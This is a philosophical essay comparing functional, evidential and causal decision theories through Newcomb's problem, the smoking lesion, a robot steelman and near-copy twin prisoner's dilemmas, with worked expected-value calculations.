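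Where the conditions hold, an FDT agent does not need the dependency graph, which nobody yet knows how to find. She can use the EDT agent's method, which, as MacDermott and colleagues point out, is to observe what happens to similar agents. In Newcomb's problem, she can use how often one-boxers found the box full as the result of her intervention. But she must first know that the conditions hold, which requires knowing whether anything upstream of F also affects the payoff. An EDT agent conditions on her act without checking this.

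How much this matters depends on whether the conditions fail in any problem worth taking seriously. MacDermott and colleagues suspect that the conditions rarely fail. Their updateless EDT conditions on the agent's decision rule, so it is close to evidential FDT. They think it differs from FDT only on problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking lesion, and they judge it "probably an adequate substitute" for FDT.

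## The smoking lesion: a common cause behind the choice

In the smoking lesion problem, which Brian Skyrms published in 1980, a common cause affects both the agent's choice and what happens to her, so the problem seems to violate a condition that Newcomb's problem meets. FDT's proponents cite it first when someone says that FDT is EDT. They say that FDT agents smoke and EDT agents refrain, so the theories can't be the same.

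In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is deciding whether to smoke. Smokers in her world often die of lung cancer, but smoking doesn't cause it. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and separately causes fatal lung cancer in 99% of those who have it. 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. The agent can't tell whether she has the lesion. She values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000.

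Suppose that half the population has the lesion, and that 90% of people with it smoke, against 10% of people without it. Nine in ten smokers then have the lesion, so a smoker's chance of cancer is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892. For someone who refrains it is 0.108. An agent who conditions on her act gets:

- smoke: 0.108 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $109,000
- refrain: 0.892 × $1,000,000 = $892,000

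If she intervenes on her act, the chance that she has the lesion stays at 50%, and so does her chance of cancer:

- smoke: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $501,000
- refrain: 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000

So the EDT agent refrains and the CDT agent smokes. Most people think the EDT agent is making a mistake, since she gives up $1,000 and gets no protection.

Allan Gibbard and William Harper pointed out in 1978 that this is Newcomb's problem with new labels. "Two-boxer" becomes "has the lesion", "the predictor expects two-boxing" becomes "gets cancer", and the probabilities can stay the same. They argued that a rational agent must therefore either one-box and refrain from smoking or two-box and smoke. An FDT agent instead one-boxes and smokes. Her graph for Newcomb's problem has a path from her algorithm's output, F, to the prediction, but her graph for the lesion problem has no path from F to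 the cancer, because nothing in the cancer's development models her reasoning.

Yudkowsky argues that even a CDT agent should accept this distinction. She would accept a binding commitment to one-box if it were offered before the predictor made its prediction. But she would turn down a binding commitment not to smoke, offered before the cancer spread, because it would do nothing for her health.

### Two graphs

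An evidential FDT agent conditions on F, so what she does depends on how the lesion comes to be correlated with smoking. Write L for the lesion, C for the cancer and A for the act. Here are two possible graphs, in both of which the payoff depends on A and C:

- **The lesion bypasses the algorithm:** F → A ← L → C
- **The lesion acts through the algorithm:** A ← F ← L → C

For the first graph, suppose that people act on impulse 80% of the time, whatever their algorithm returns. On impulse, those with the lesion smoke and those without it don't. The other 20% of the time they do what their algorithm returns, and F is equally likely to be "smoke" or "refrain" whether or not they have the lesion. This gives the same smoking rates as before, 90% and 10%, so the plain EDT agent still calculates $109,000 for smoking and $892,000 for refraining, and refrains. But F carries no information about the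 lesion, so conditioning on F leaves the chance of cancer at 50% and only changes how likely the agent is to smoke, which is 60% if F is "smoke" and 40% if F is "refrain". The expected values are $500,600 for "smoke" and $500,400 for "refrain". Intervening on F gives the same values, so FDT and evidential FDT agents both prefer "smoke".

Bas van Fraassen once suggested a gene rather like this, which affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Schwarz discusses it in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, another of his blog posts on the evidentialist Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. Ahmed answers that the agent's real choice in such a case is between *trying* to smoke and not smoking. Trying is no evidence of the gene, so EDT recommends trying, and Schwarz thinks this is right. However, an attempt is much closer to F than to A. Ahmed defends EDT by changing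 what the agent conditions on, and an evidentialist who does this whenever act and decision differ is already close to evidential FDT.

In the second graph, the lesion changes what the algorithm returns. Suppose 90% of people with the lesion have an algorithm that returns "smoke", as do 10% of people without it, and everyone does what their algorithm returns. Conditioning on F now gives $109,000 for "smoke" and $892,000 for "refrain", so evidential FDT agents refrain. Intervening on F gives $501,000 for "smoke" and $500,000 for "refrain", so FDT agents smoke. If this graph is ever the right one, the first step of the collapse claim fails.

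### Can a lesion change what a function returns?

Proponents of FDT reply that a lesion can't change a mathematical fact. It can change which function a person runs by changing their brain, but not what a given function returns for a given input.

Yudkowsky and Soares model the problem this way. Fiona, their FDT agent, values smoking at $1,000 if she has the lesion and at −$1 if she doesn't. These two sets of preferences give two decision functions, labelled here F-with and F-without. The lesion determines which function controls her act, so the model has arrows into the act from the lesion and from both functions, but no arrows into either function.

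Suppose Fiona has the lesion but doesn't know it. She gives a 50% chance to having it, a 90% chance to F-with being "smoke", and a 10% chance to F-without being "smoke". When she sets F-with by hand, she gets:

- F-with is "smoke": 0.5 × ($10,000 + $1,000) + 0.5 × ($990,000 + 0.1 × $1,000) = $500,550
- F-with is "refrain": 0.5 × $10,000 + 0.5 × ($990,000 + 0.1 × $1,000) = $500,050

The difference is $500 instead of $1,000 because F-with has only a 50% chance of being the function that controls her. The paper gives the general form of this calculation only for intervening. But since no arrow points into F-with, the proof given for Newcomb's problem applies, and conditioning on F-with gives the same two values. Conditioning on the *act* in this model again gives $109,000 and $892,000. So in the paper's graph, FDT disagrees with plain EDT about the smoking lesion but agrees with evidential FDT.

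Fiona has to make her suppositions about F-with, but she doesn't know that F-with is her function. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that she can't learn this by introspection. Her calculation refers to the right variable because of how she is built. If she could only suppose "whichever function I am running returns 'smoke'", she would be supposing something contingent that the lesion makes more likely, which puts her back in the second graph. An agent who is unsure which function she runs, and can refer to it only as "mine", will refrain if she conditions and smoke if she intervenes.

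Schwarz's suggestion that an agent should suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A" runs into this problem. Being that kind of agent is a contingent fact, so supposing it avoids the counterpossible, but this also means that a lesion can be one of its causes. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar variant of their theory, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. They reject it for another reason. In Newcomb's problem, she would still have to imagine the predictor treating her actual function as if it behaved like the other one, which is again a counterpossible.

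Someone might also deny that an FDT agent can have the lesion. A commenter on the philosopher William MacAskill's essay *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* argues that a procedure with "a disposition to smoke" is a different procedure from FDT, and would need a theory of how to act when unsure of one's own dispositions. The commenter grants that humans are in this position all the time and that such a theory would be worth having.

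One mathematical fact might still be evidence about another that it doesn't influence, which would be a logical version of the smoking lesion. Troll Bridge, a later case, has roughly that form.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the smoking lesion "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it, partly because it is unfair to EDT. If everyone in the agent's population follows EDT, nobody smokes, and smoking isn't correlated with the lesion. For the EDT agent's beliefs to be accurate, she must live among people who decide in some other way, without knowing that she is different. A population of Fionas would produce the correlation, since those with the lesion would smoke and the rest would save their dollar. *Smoking Lesion*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, likewise calls the problem "needlessly confusing" and refers readers to an equivalent one about toxoplasmosis.

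### The tickle defence and ratification

Evidentialists have their own argument that the agent should smoke, the tickle defence, which Ellery Eells developed in the 1980s. The lesion presumably makes people smoke by giving them an urge, and an agent can notice an urge. If she feels one, she already has evidence that she has the lesion, and smoking gives her no further evidence.

Suppose that 90% of people with the lesion feel the urge, that 10% of people without it do, and that the lesion affects smoking only through the urge. An agent who feels the urge has a 90% chance of having the lesion and a 10.8% chance of avoiding cancer, whether or not she smokes. Smoking is worth $109,000 to her and refraining $108,000. If she felt no urge but would enjoy smoking just as much, both values would be $784,000 higher, and smoking would still be worth $1,000 more. An EDT agent conditions on everything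 she has observed, including her own urges, so she smokes.

Schwarz identifies two assumptions in this argument. One is that the gene works through desire, which van Fraassen's example gives reason to doubt. The other, which worries him more, is that the agent knows her own desires. Under EDT, she should choose what is best given her actual beliefs and desires, and she can do that without knowing what they are. Ahmed suggests that she would learn her desires by deliberating, since someone who decides to smoke becomes confident that she will. Schwarz replies that this comes too late. While she is only fairly confident, learning that she smokes would still be bad news. Once she is certain, she can no longer condition on refraining, so refraining has no expected value to compare with that of smoking.

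Another of Ahmed's arguments doesn't assume that the agent knows her own desires. Suppose an EDT agent refrains from smoking because smoking is worse news than refraining, and she knows that this is her reason. Then she can learn from refraining only that she chooses by EDT, which is no evidence about the gene. So smoking isn't worse news after all, which contradicts the assumption.

Schwarz isn't sure he follows this argument, and offers a case that avoids it. In "Smoking Lesion 2", the gene causes a desire to smoke so strong that people who have it would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. People without the gene have at most a weak desire to smoke. The agent's desire is weak, but she doesn't know this. Everyone with the gene smokes, so if she refrains, she can be confident that she doesn't have it. EDT therefore tells her to refrain. Schwarz thinks this is clearly bad advice,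 though he isn't fully convinced that the case is coherent.

Smoking Lesion 2 is also a better test than the original in one respect, because the correlation exists even if everyone follows EDT. EDT agents with the gene would smoke and those without it would refrain, so Yudkowsky and Soares's complaint about unfairness doesn't apply. But we learn nothing new about evidential FDT from it. An agent who can condition on what the weak-desire function returns learns nothing about the gene and smokes, while one who can condition only on what "my function" returns is in the same position as the EDT agent and refrains.

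Richard Jeffrey's alternative to the tickle is **ratification**. The agent supposes that she has finally decided on an option and checks whether it still looks best given that news. In the smoking lesion (going back to the original smoking rates):

- Suppose she has decided to refrain. She probably doesn't have the lesion, and refraining is worth $892,000. But smoking at the last moment would be worth $893,000, so refraining fails the test.
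- Suppose she has decided to smoke. Smoking is worth $109,000 and changing her mind is worth $108,000, so smoking passes.

Ratification therefore makes the EDT agent smoke, but it also makes her take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is the only choice she would still prefer after deciding on it. If she has decided to one-box, box B is probably full, and she expects $991,000 from taking both boxes and $990,000 from taking only box B. If she has decided to two-box, she expects $11,000 from taking both boxes and $10,000 from taking only box B.

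Yudkowsky and Soares object that both the tickle defence and ratification can be seen as ways of pushing the agent's probability of one-boxing to zero. EDT can give the better answer in either the smoking lesion or Newcomb's problem, but no version of it both smokes and one-boxes, as FDT does.

Evidential FDT recommends both smoking and one-boxing, at least to an agent who can refer to the function she runs. She conditions on F, which carries information about the prediction but none about the lesion. She therefore doesn't need the tickle defence to justify smoking, and she avoids the two-boxing it would lead to in Newcomb's problem. The combination that Yudkowsky and Soares promote comes from replacing the act with F and doesn't depend on the do-operator.

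The charge against EDT is also too broad, because self-knowledge doesn't always lead to two-boxing. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Demski says the result depends on whether the predictor can predict the agent's action better than she can. If it can't, an EDT agent learns to two-box, as in Demski's theorem. If it can, her act is still evidence about what is in the box, so she one-boxes. He expects a CDT agent to one-box too in that case, under some contentious assumptions about how such agents learn, because no experiment she could run would show that her act doesn't cause the prediction.

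### Robots that don't know what they want

In the same exchange, Beckstead suggested the smoking lesion as a case where FDT and updateless EDT disagree. Demski replied that even ordinary EDT and CDT agents make the same choice there. Garrabrant's reason was that "Bayesians get the tickle defense", meaning that an ideal Bayesian knows her own reasons for choosing, so she smokes.

Separating the theories therefore requires an agent that can't see some of the inputs to its own decision. Demski designed such a case, the smoking lesion steelman. A factory has made equal numbers of two kinds of robot. Smoke-lovers value smoking at +10, and the others value it at −1 because cigarettes cost money. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys all of them, whether or not they smoke. Every robot values being destroyed at −100. Each robot has one module that holds its beliefs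 and another that makes its decisions. The decision module uses the robot's utility function, but the belief module has no access to that function or to the decision module's workings, so there is no tickle.

The robots follow EDT, except that every robot tries each act at least some small fraction of the time, say 1%. The robots that don't love smoking smoke 1% of the time. If smoke-lovers also smoked 1% of the time, smoking would be no evidence of being a smoke-lover, so they would choose to smoke. If they smoked much more often, smoking would be strong evidence of being on the hunter's list, so they would stop. Their behaviour settles where they smoke about 1.5% of the time. At that rate, smoking raises the chance of being a smoke-lover by ten percentage points, which adds an expected loss of 10 and cancels the pleasure of smoking. Both options are then worth about −50.

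A smoke-lover that follows CDT smokes. It assigns a 50% chance to being on the list either way, so it expects −40 from smoking and −50 from not smoking. Demski thought CDT was right here and that going updateless wouldn't help EDT, because the robot couldn't adopt a standpoint more ignorant than the one it already had. If so, the steelman is also a counterexample to updateless EDT, and therefore a threat to evidential FDT. He admitted the robots were badly designed, but thought their ignorance was a fair model of one way humans fail to know their own values.

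One critic replied by keeping the robots and changing the payoffs so that no robot minds being destroyed. A smoke-lover gains 10 from smoking if the hunter then destroys it, but loses 90 if it survives, because smoking makes it very ill. Not smoking is worth 0. The other robots have no reason to smoke. A smoke-lover that follows CDT assigns a 50% probability to being destroyed, calculates that smoking is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 90 = −40, and refrains. But every smoke-lover is on the hunter's list, so this one would have gained 10. A smoke-lover that follows EDT reasons that only smoke-lovers smoke, so if it smokes it is certainly on the list. It therefore smokes and gains 10.

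Another participant defended CDT with a story that has the same payoffs. A magic sword helps good people do heroic things and gives evil people a terrible lifelong itch, and nobody knows for sure whether she is good or evil. It seems reasonable for someone who thinks she is probably evil to leave the sword alone. A real person might feel a warm glow at the thought of wielding it and conclude that she is good, but then she would be using information that the robots don't have.

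Demski called the modified example excellent. He said he wanted a theory that used the information in the agent's choice without treating her utility function as something she could control. He proposed a rule that compares each act with its alternative while holding fixed what the act reveals, but he gave up most of his claims for it when the critic showed that it could still go wrong in the modified example.

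According to the critic, the robots' calculation is inconsistent. A smoke-lover estimates its chance of being a smoke-lover as if it didn't know its utility function, then uses that same function to value the outcomes. If the critic is right, the steelman shows a problem with combining beliefs and values in this way, and it gives much less support for intervening over conditioning. A version of Fiona's method would also solve the problem. A smoke-lover that conditioned on the output of the *smoke-lovers'* function would learn nothing about its own type and would smoke. But Demski's robots can't tell that this is the function to condition on.

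### Does conditioning on confounders always work?

Vassend's *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Ergo, 2022) describes the tickle and the ratified decision as ways of conditioning on a confounder, a variable that explains why an act and an outcome are correlated when the act doesn't cause the outcome. The tickle lies on the path from gene to smoking, so holding it fixed removes the correlation just as holding the gene fixed would. Sophisticated evidentialists don't usually describe their approach this way, but from a causalist's point of view they are using evidential tools to imitate CDT.

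Vassend argues that the imitation fails in some ordinary situations, with no predictors or lesions, where the best act won't influence the outcome. EDT can't represent these situations, because under EDT an act is never best if the agent thinks it makes no difference to the outcome.

For example, suppose a patient has a 60% chance of recovering if she does nothing, 50% if she takes one drug and 40% if she takes another, and she thinks she is equally likely to do each. Her overall chance of recovery is then 50%. Conditioning on doing nothing raises it to 60%, so in evidential terms doing nothing promotes recovery. The best option is always above the overall probability unless all the options are equally good, because the overall probability is a weighted average of the probabilities given each option. This example has no confounder to condition on. A causalist can say, as seems obvious, that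 doing nothing leaves the illness to run its course and the drugs make it worse.

The EDT agent still does nothing, which is the right choice, but Vassend objects to her reasons. He argues that a complete theory of rational action should explain why an act is best, and that people who lack precise probabilities often have to choose by reasoning of this kind. He also warns that the difference between EDT and CDT disappears if evidentialists may justify their probabilities in any way they like, including by causal reasoning.

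The same arithmetic applies to probabilities conditional on F, so evidential FDT has the same limitation. Vassend's argument therefore gives some support to the view that conditioning and intervening are different concepts, even where they always lead to the same choice. It does not include a problem in which FDT and evidential FDT agents would choose differently.

### From lesion to predictor

FDT's treatment of the lesion relies on distinguishing things that merely correlate with a decision from things that depend on it. Some cases are hard to classify. *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems*, a LessWrong post, describes a Newcomb's problem in which most two-boxers have a certain gene and one-boxers lack it. The predictor looks at the agent's DNA, without modeling the agent's reasoning, and fills box B if the gene is missing.

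An EDT agent who doesn't know whether she has the gene takes one box. *Did EDT get it right all along?* defends that choice but reports that most people on the forum seem to favour two-boxing, including Yudkowsky and Wei Dai. Dai's agent conditions on what its source code outputs, so his view fits the analysis above, if the post reports it correctly. A gene may influence which code someone runs, but learning what a *known* piece of code outputs is no evidence about the gene. A comment on the post takes an even stricter view of logical dependence, arguing that it is "shattered" if the predictor examined the agent ten years ago and worked out what she would have done then, so she should two-box.

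MacAskill argues that FDT has no sharp line to use here. Suppose a process S makes people one-box and also causes the money to be in the box. If S does this directly, then under FDT the agent should two-box. Now suppose S affects the money through a second person, who sees from S that the agent will one-box and puts the money in. MacAskill presumes that under FDT the agent should now one-box, and finds it arbitrary that involving another person should matter so much. He then imagines making S more and more like a predictor through tiny physical changes. At some point the right choice under FDT must flip, and he finds it very implausible that so small a change could determine what is rational.

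In the replies under the essay, a MIRI staff member says the first case misreads FDT. In the simplest graph, S is upstream of the decision and the second person only passes along its influence, so the agent should still two-box. On the second case, the staff member and Demski both point out that sudden switches are common when an agent picks the best of several options. If one hotel's price rises a cent at a time, the traveller eventually books the other. CDT can also switch suddenly when an agent is unsure of the causal structure and her probabilities shift slightly.

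A calculation supports them, provided that dependence can come in degrees. Let *k* be the chance that the predictor models the agent's algorithm with 99% accuracy, and suppose that otherwise she predicts from the gene. Intervening on F changes the chance of a full box by 0.98 × *k*, which is worth $980,000 × *k*, while two-boxing adds $1,000. An FDT agent therefore one-boxes once *k* passes about 0.1%. The value of each option changes smoothly with *k*, and the two options are worth the same at the switching point.

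But MacAskill's point is partly about where *k* comes from. Nobody has a way to work out how much a given physical process depends on a given function, and he calls FDT a "promissory note" until someone finds one. In his example, a predictor goes by nationality, because Scots tend to one-box and the English don't. Demski thinks even this prediction could depend somewhat on the function. Perhaps 10% of Scots heard a certain fairy tale as children, and it shaped how they reason about boxes. If one of them reasoned differently, the others might too, though they might be too few to change the prediction.

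An EDT agent doesn't need to estimate *k*. If the prediction is based on nationality and she knows which group she belongs to, her act gives her no further evidence about the prediction, so she two-boxes. If the predictor uses a gene she can't observe, she one-boxes even when *k* is zero. An evidential FDT agent who knows which function she runs has the same 0.1% threshold as an FDT agent. If she doesn't know, and can only condition on what "my algorithm" returns, she one-boxes even when *k* is zero, like the EDT agent who can't observe her gene.

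## The prisoner's dilemma between near copies

A predictor may use a model of the agent's reasoning or a gene unrelated to that reasoning. It is harder to say how an agent should treat another person who reasons almost exactly as she does. The usual test is the prisoner's dilemma between twins.

Yudkowsky and Soares open their paper with the exact version. An agent and her twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. They can't communicate, but each knows that the other reasons in the same way from the same considerations. The agent's payoffs are:

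| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with a cooperating twin in place of a full box. David Lewis showed in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure. A CDT agent defects, because she can't affect her twin's choice and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever that choice is. Her twin does the same, so each gets $1,000.

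FDT and EDT agents both cooperate, because both value cooperating at $1,000,000 and defecting at $1,000. One function determines both twins' acts, so when an FDT agent supposes that it returns "cooperate", she supposes that her twin cooperates too. An EDT agent treats her own act as conclusive evidence of her twin's. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that EDT agents already cooperated here, but they say FDT agents use a method closer to CDT's. The difference in method doesn't affect the result when the twins are exact copies. The four conditions from Newcomb's problem all hold, as long as the agent isn't certain what she will do.

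### Two programs that approximate one ideal

Few agents ever meet an exact twin. Kollin (2022), in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma*, argues that FDT agents stop cooperating once the twins differ even slightly. The argument goes as follows:

1. No real agent computes what FDT recommends exactly. She might estimate expected utilities from random samples, or use rules of thumb when planning gets too hard.
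2. Another agent will take different shortcuts. The two therefore run different functions, F₁ and F₂, and "F₁ returns 'cooperate'" and "F₂ returns 'cooperate'" are separate mathematical statements.
3. Both functions approximate the same ideal theory, U. Each returns what U would recommend with some probability, which depends on things like computing power. Given U's recommendation, an error in one function is no evidence of an error in the other.
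4. The graph is therefore F₁ ← U → F₂, with no path leading forward from F₁ to F₂.

An agent who follows the published FDT formula intervenes on F₁. This cuts the arrow from U to F₁, so her probabilities for F₂ do not change. An evidential FDT agent conditions on F₁, which changes her beliefs about U and therefore about F₂.

Suppose the other agent chooses as she does 90% of the time, whichever option she picks. If she conditions on F₁, she gets:

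- cooperate: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- defect: 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000

If she intervenes on F₁, the other agent's chance of cooperating stays fixed, and defecting is worth $1,000 more whatever that chance is.

So the evidential FDT agent cooperates, while the FDT agent defects for the same reason a CDT agent does. The two players don't have to be very similar for the evidential agent to cooperate. With these payoffs, she cooperates whenever their choices match more than 50.05% of the time.

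Kollin accepts that evidential agents may sometimes fail to cooperate. If they have too little computing power, they may not take the correlation into account. Their choices might also not be correlated enough if the two agents started from a few basic principles and grew more sophisticated separately, instead of working down from a shared ideal.

### A common cause made of mathematics

The path F₁ ← U → F₂ → payoff is an open back-door path, like the one in the smoking lesion when the lesion acts through the algorithm. In the smoking lesion, proponents of FDT could reply that nothing physical changes what a function returns. They can't make that reply here, because U is mathematical, like F₁.

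Kollin suggests a rough meaning for the arrows. One statement logically causes another if people prove the first and then use it to prove the second. Two statements are logically correlated if learning one is evidence about the other, for instance because they share a cause. Kollin admits to not having a firm understanding of these notions, or a strong argument that the arrows run from the ideal to its approximations. But the FDT agent's defection doesn't depend on getting those arrows right. If no path leads forward from F₁ to F₂, intervening on F₁ doesn't change F₂, whatever explains the correlation.

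Most people side with the agent who ignores the common cause in the smoking lesion, but here many will side with the agent who uses it. It seems absurd for two agents who nearly always choose alike to give up almost a million dollars each because they round their numbers differently. Kollin assumes, without further argument, that a reasonable theory recommends cooperating with a similar opponent. Kollin also finds the smoking lesion unpersuasive as a case against conditioning, because the agent should smoke if the tickle defence applies and isn't really making a choice if it doesn't. Anyone who finds the lesion persuasive has to explain why a common cause should matter in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the smoking lesion.

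If Kollin's graph is right, the first step of the collapse claim fails in a fairly ordinary problem. The second step holds, because when each agent does what her function returns, conditioning on the act gives the same expected payoffs, $900,000 and $101,000, as conditioning on F₁. So EDT and evidential FDT agents cooperate, while FDT agents defect. Evidential FDT agents make the more popular choice here, as they did in Yudkowsky and Soares's model of the smoking lesion.

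### If the agent already knows the ideal answer

The evidential FDT agent's reasons for cooperating depend on her being unsure what U recommends. The 90% match arises, for example, if she thinks U is equally likely to recommend either option and each function matches U about 94.7% of the time. But if she had worked out that U almost certainly recommends cooperating and F₁ then returned "defect", she would attribute that output to an error in her own approximation, which is no evidence about the other agent. Kollin briefly mentions the condition that the correlation matters only if nothing screens it off.

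With the same 94.7% accuracy, conditioning on F₁ gives:

| Her confidence that U recommends "cooperate" | F₁ is "cooperate" | F₁ is "defect" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 99% | $946,710 | $810,970 |
| 99.999% | $947,213 | $948,053 |

She starts to prefer defecting once her confidence passes about 99.994%. The slipping hand in Newcomb's problem had a similar effect on EDT agents but not on evidential FDT agents. Here the effect extends to evidential FDT agents too, because the errors are inside the algorithm.

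It isn't clear that the agent should stop there. She now has a reason to defect, and the other agent may well have found the same reason. Defecting for that reason isn't a random error, so the two agents' departures from U are no longer independent, and her choice is again evidence about the other's. Kollin treats an approximation as an ideal plus noise, which doesn't cover agents who reason about their own approximations. But the case for conditioning is weaker in textbook dilemmas, where the ideal answer is easy to work out, than in messy ones.

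### Looking for something the agents share

A defender of FDT could say that the two agents might be running the same function. As with the predictor who might go by a gene, a chance of just over 0.1% would be enough for an FDT agent to cooperate. Kollin thinks the chance is too small, since there are probably infinitely many ways to approximate a theory and any difference breaks the link between the agents' choices. But Kollin gives no estimate, and the chance required depends on the payoffs. If defecting added $100,000 instead of $1,000, an FDT agent would cooperate only if the chance were just over 10% or higher.

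The two agents might also differ in general but both do exactly what the ideal recommends in simple situations, perhaps including the standard prisoner's dilemma. They would then share that part of the ideal function, and intervening on it would change both acts. Kollin replies that they would have to divide up the possible situations in exactly the same way, and that an agent with more computing power would follow the ideal in more situations. This requirement seems too strict, because an agent who follows the published formula intervenes on her function's output for one input, so the two functions don't obviously have to agree on every other input. Kollin considers treating each situation separately, and answers that bounded agents may not be able to tell all the possible situations apart, especially if they vary continuously. Kollin's better answer is that real situations are messy, and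 hardly any agent follows the ideal in them with a probability close to one.

Different inputs cause a problem even for agents running the same program. In most real prisoner's dilemmas, the players value the outcomes at least slightly differently, so their inputs differ. Intervening on what the function returns for player 1's input needn't change what it returns for player 2's. To fix this, Kollin proposes that each player choose a policy without assuming which side she is on, such as "cooperate as player 1 and cooperate as player 2". Yudkowsky and Soares say that choosing policies matters in some problems with several agents.

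Approximators might also settle on the same shortcuts because some stand out as natural choices, which game theorists call Schelling points. Kollin accepts that this could happen but thinks it helps evidential agents more, because they benefit from any increase in similarity, while FDT agents benefit only from an exact match. The agents would also have to use the same method even if one of them could run a better one.

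### Reasoning as if one were the ideal

The agent knows that the other agent's function approximates U, so she might imagine intervening on U instead of on F₁. With the numbers above, if she supposes that U recommends cooperating, she expects about $947,300, because the other agent then cooperates 94.7% of the time. If she supposes that U recommends defecting, she expects about $53,700. She would therefore try to cooperate.

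Kollin doubts that this method works. Suppose the other player also reasons as if she were the ideal. The agent can predict that the other will imagine a game between two ideal players and cooperate in it. An ideal player who expects cooperation anyway does better by defecting, so the agent defects. The other player can reason the same way, and both end up with $1,000. If the other player doesn't reason as if she were the ideal, the two face different problems, and what the ideal recommends in the agent's problem doesn't control what the other does in hers.

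The agents could again avoid this problem by choosing a policy for both roles. But Kollin points out that both would have to do this, and that they might have to give up some computing power or use a worse approximation than they are capable of. Kollin is also unsure whether an agent who imagines being the ideal has any influence over the other or is only pretending to.

The same issue comes up with Newcomb's predictor. If she approximates the agent's function, an arrow runs from F₁ to the prediction, and an FDT agent one-boxes. But she might be a good psychologist who works out separately what the ideal theory recommends. The prediction and F₁ would then be linked only by a common source, and an FDT agent might take both boxes. Kollin jokes that a more confrontational title for the post would have said that FDT two-boxes.

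### Who decides where the variables go?

A commenter on Kollin's post objects that the post takes the rules for logical variables too seriously. People add these variables to a model to get a practical picture of what happens when they decide. Different agents may draw them differently, and the history of their software doesn't determine how. On this view, near copies may share a variable if that makes for a good model.

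This fits the calculator example well, since Yudkowsky and Soares allow that one of the two calculators may occasionally go wrong. They say that errors in a predictor's model leave the link between the predictor and the agent "weakened, but not eliminated". Near copies could be two slightly unreliable devices for computing U. An agent who sees them this way would be right to intervene on U.

The commenter's reply lets FDT agents cooperate, but the agents then need a rule for when two functions may share a variable. If the rule is that the functions' outputs correlate strongly enough, the agent is using conditional probabilities to draw the graph, and the do-operator adds little to conditioning. Such a rule might also let the smoking lesion share a variable with her algorithm, since the lesion can correlate just as strongly with the algorithm's output. To let near copies share a variable but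 not lesions, proponents need to say what makes two algorithms similar in the relevant way.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* seems to assume such an account in its 2017 workshop version, which MIRI lists separately from the revised journal article. There, an FDT agent reasons that her twin will defect if she does because the twin is running "(a close approximation of)" her algorithm. Kollin objects that Levinstein and Soares never explain why a close approximation is enough.

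*Cheating Death in Damascus* says that if a predictor runs a decent but imperfect approximation of the agent, the two outputs should still vary together. This requires a notion of similarity between distinct algorithms, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has a full theory of it. It therefore treats the point as something a future theory must deliver. The paper's discussion of Newcomb's problem is even closer to evidential reasoning. It argues that the predictor's algorithm must be "very highly correlated with the agent's algorithm", and concludes from this that intervening on the agent's output changes the chance that the box is full. But in Kollin's graph, F₁ and F₂ are also highly correlated, and intervening on one does not affect the other.

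Some of FDT's everyday applications depend on the same assumption. Yudkowsky and Soares describe ten agents who each get $1,000,000 if all ten pay $1,000 to vote. They say FDT agents will vote because each recognises that the others reason symmetrically. If the ten are only near copies with separate variables, each should treat the other nine votes as fixed and vote only if she already thinks there is more than a 0.1% chance that all nine others will.

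### Is the twin another agent?

Kollin compares FDT agents' success with exact twins to that of an odd kind of CDT agent, who believes that anything physically identical to her, apart from location, *is* her. She will cooperate with a perfect copy because she regards the copy's act as her own. But if someone paints one of their rooms a slightly different colour, she and the copy are no longer identical, so she defects. Kollin wouldn't count her cooperation in CDT's favour, since it depends on such an unrealistic case.

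Kollin later developed this comparison into a second argument. Garrabrant treats identifying with an algorithm or with a physical object as one way in which decision theories differ. Kollin thinks this is a question about what agents are, and that we should settle it before comparing decision theories. Yudkowsky and Soares instead rank FDT, CDT and EDT by how much utility their followers achieve. They consider only what they call fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. Kollin objects that FDT and CDT agents don't face the same problem even in the twin prisoner's dilemma, because an FDT agent sees one agent in two rooms, while a CDT agent sees two agents. Kollin likens comparing their winnings to comparing two utilitarian theories that differ only over which beings are conscious. The theories will recommend different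 acts, but we learn nothing of substance about ethics from that difference.

Kollin invents "genetic decision theory", whose followers think that an agent is her genetic material. Identical twins then count as one agent, so a follower cooperates with her identical twin and expects $1,000,000. She appears to outperform CDT agents, but only because she has arbitrarily decided whom to count as herself.

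One commenter replied that the genetic view is false because identical twins sometimes make different choices, so anyone who treats them as one agent is making a mistake that others can detect. Another pointed out that a genetic decision theorist would cooperate with a twin who follows a different theory, and the twin would exploit her. Kollin agrees that the genetic view is bad, and says the point is that people should reject it because it makes false predictions, which they can do without checking who ends up richer.

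Suppose identical twins choose alike 60% of the time. The genetic decision theorist expects $1,000,000 from cooperating but gets $600,000 on average, so her forecast is wrong. Cooperating is still the better option for someone who conditions on her own choice, since defecting is worth only $401,000 to her. Good results alone therefore don't show that an agent is right about whom she is identical to. The algorithmic view does better than the genetic one because exact copies given the same input do choose alike, but it doesn't follow that near copies do.

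Another suggestion was to release followers of each theory into a simulated world full of predictors and stranded hitchhikers and see who wins. The result would depend on how often each problem came up. Kollin says that a world with many counterfactual muggings would favour FDT agents, and that other mixtures would leave them poorer. Kollin has some sympathy for using our intuitions about particular problems to choose between views of what an agent is, because it can be hard to tell whether an intuition is about agents or about how they should choose. But Yudkowsky and Soares value cooperation with a twin for the money it brings, so Kollin doubts that they are using intuitions in this way.

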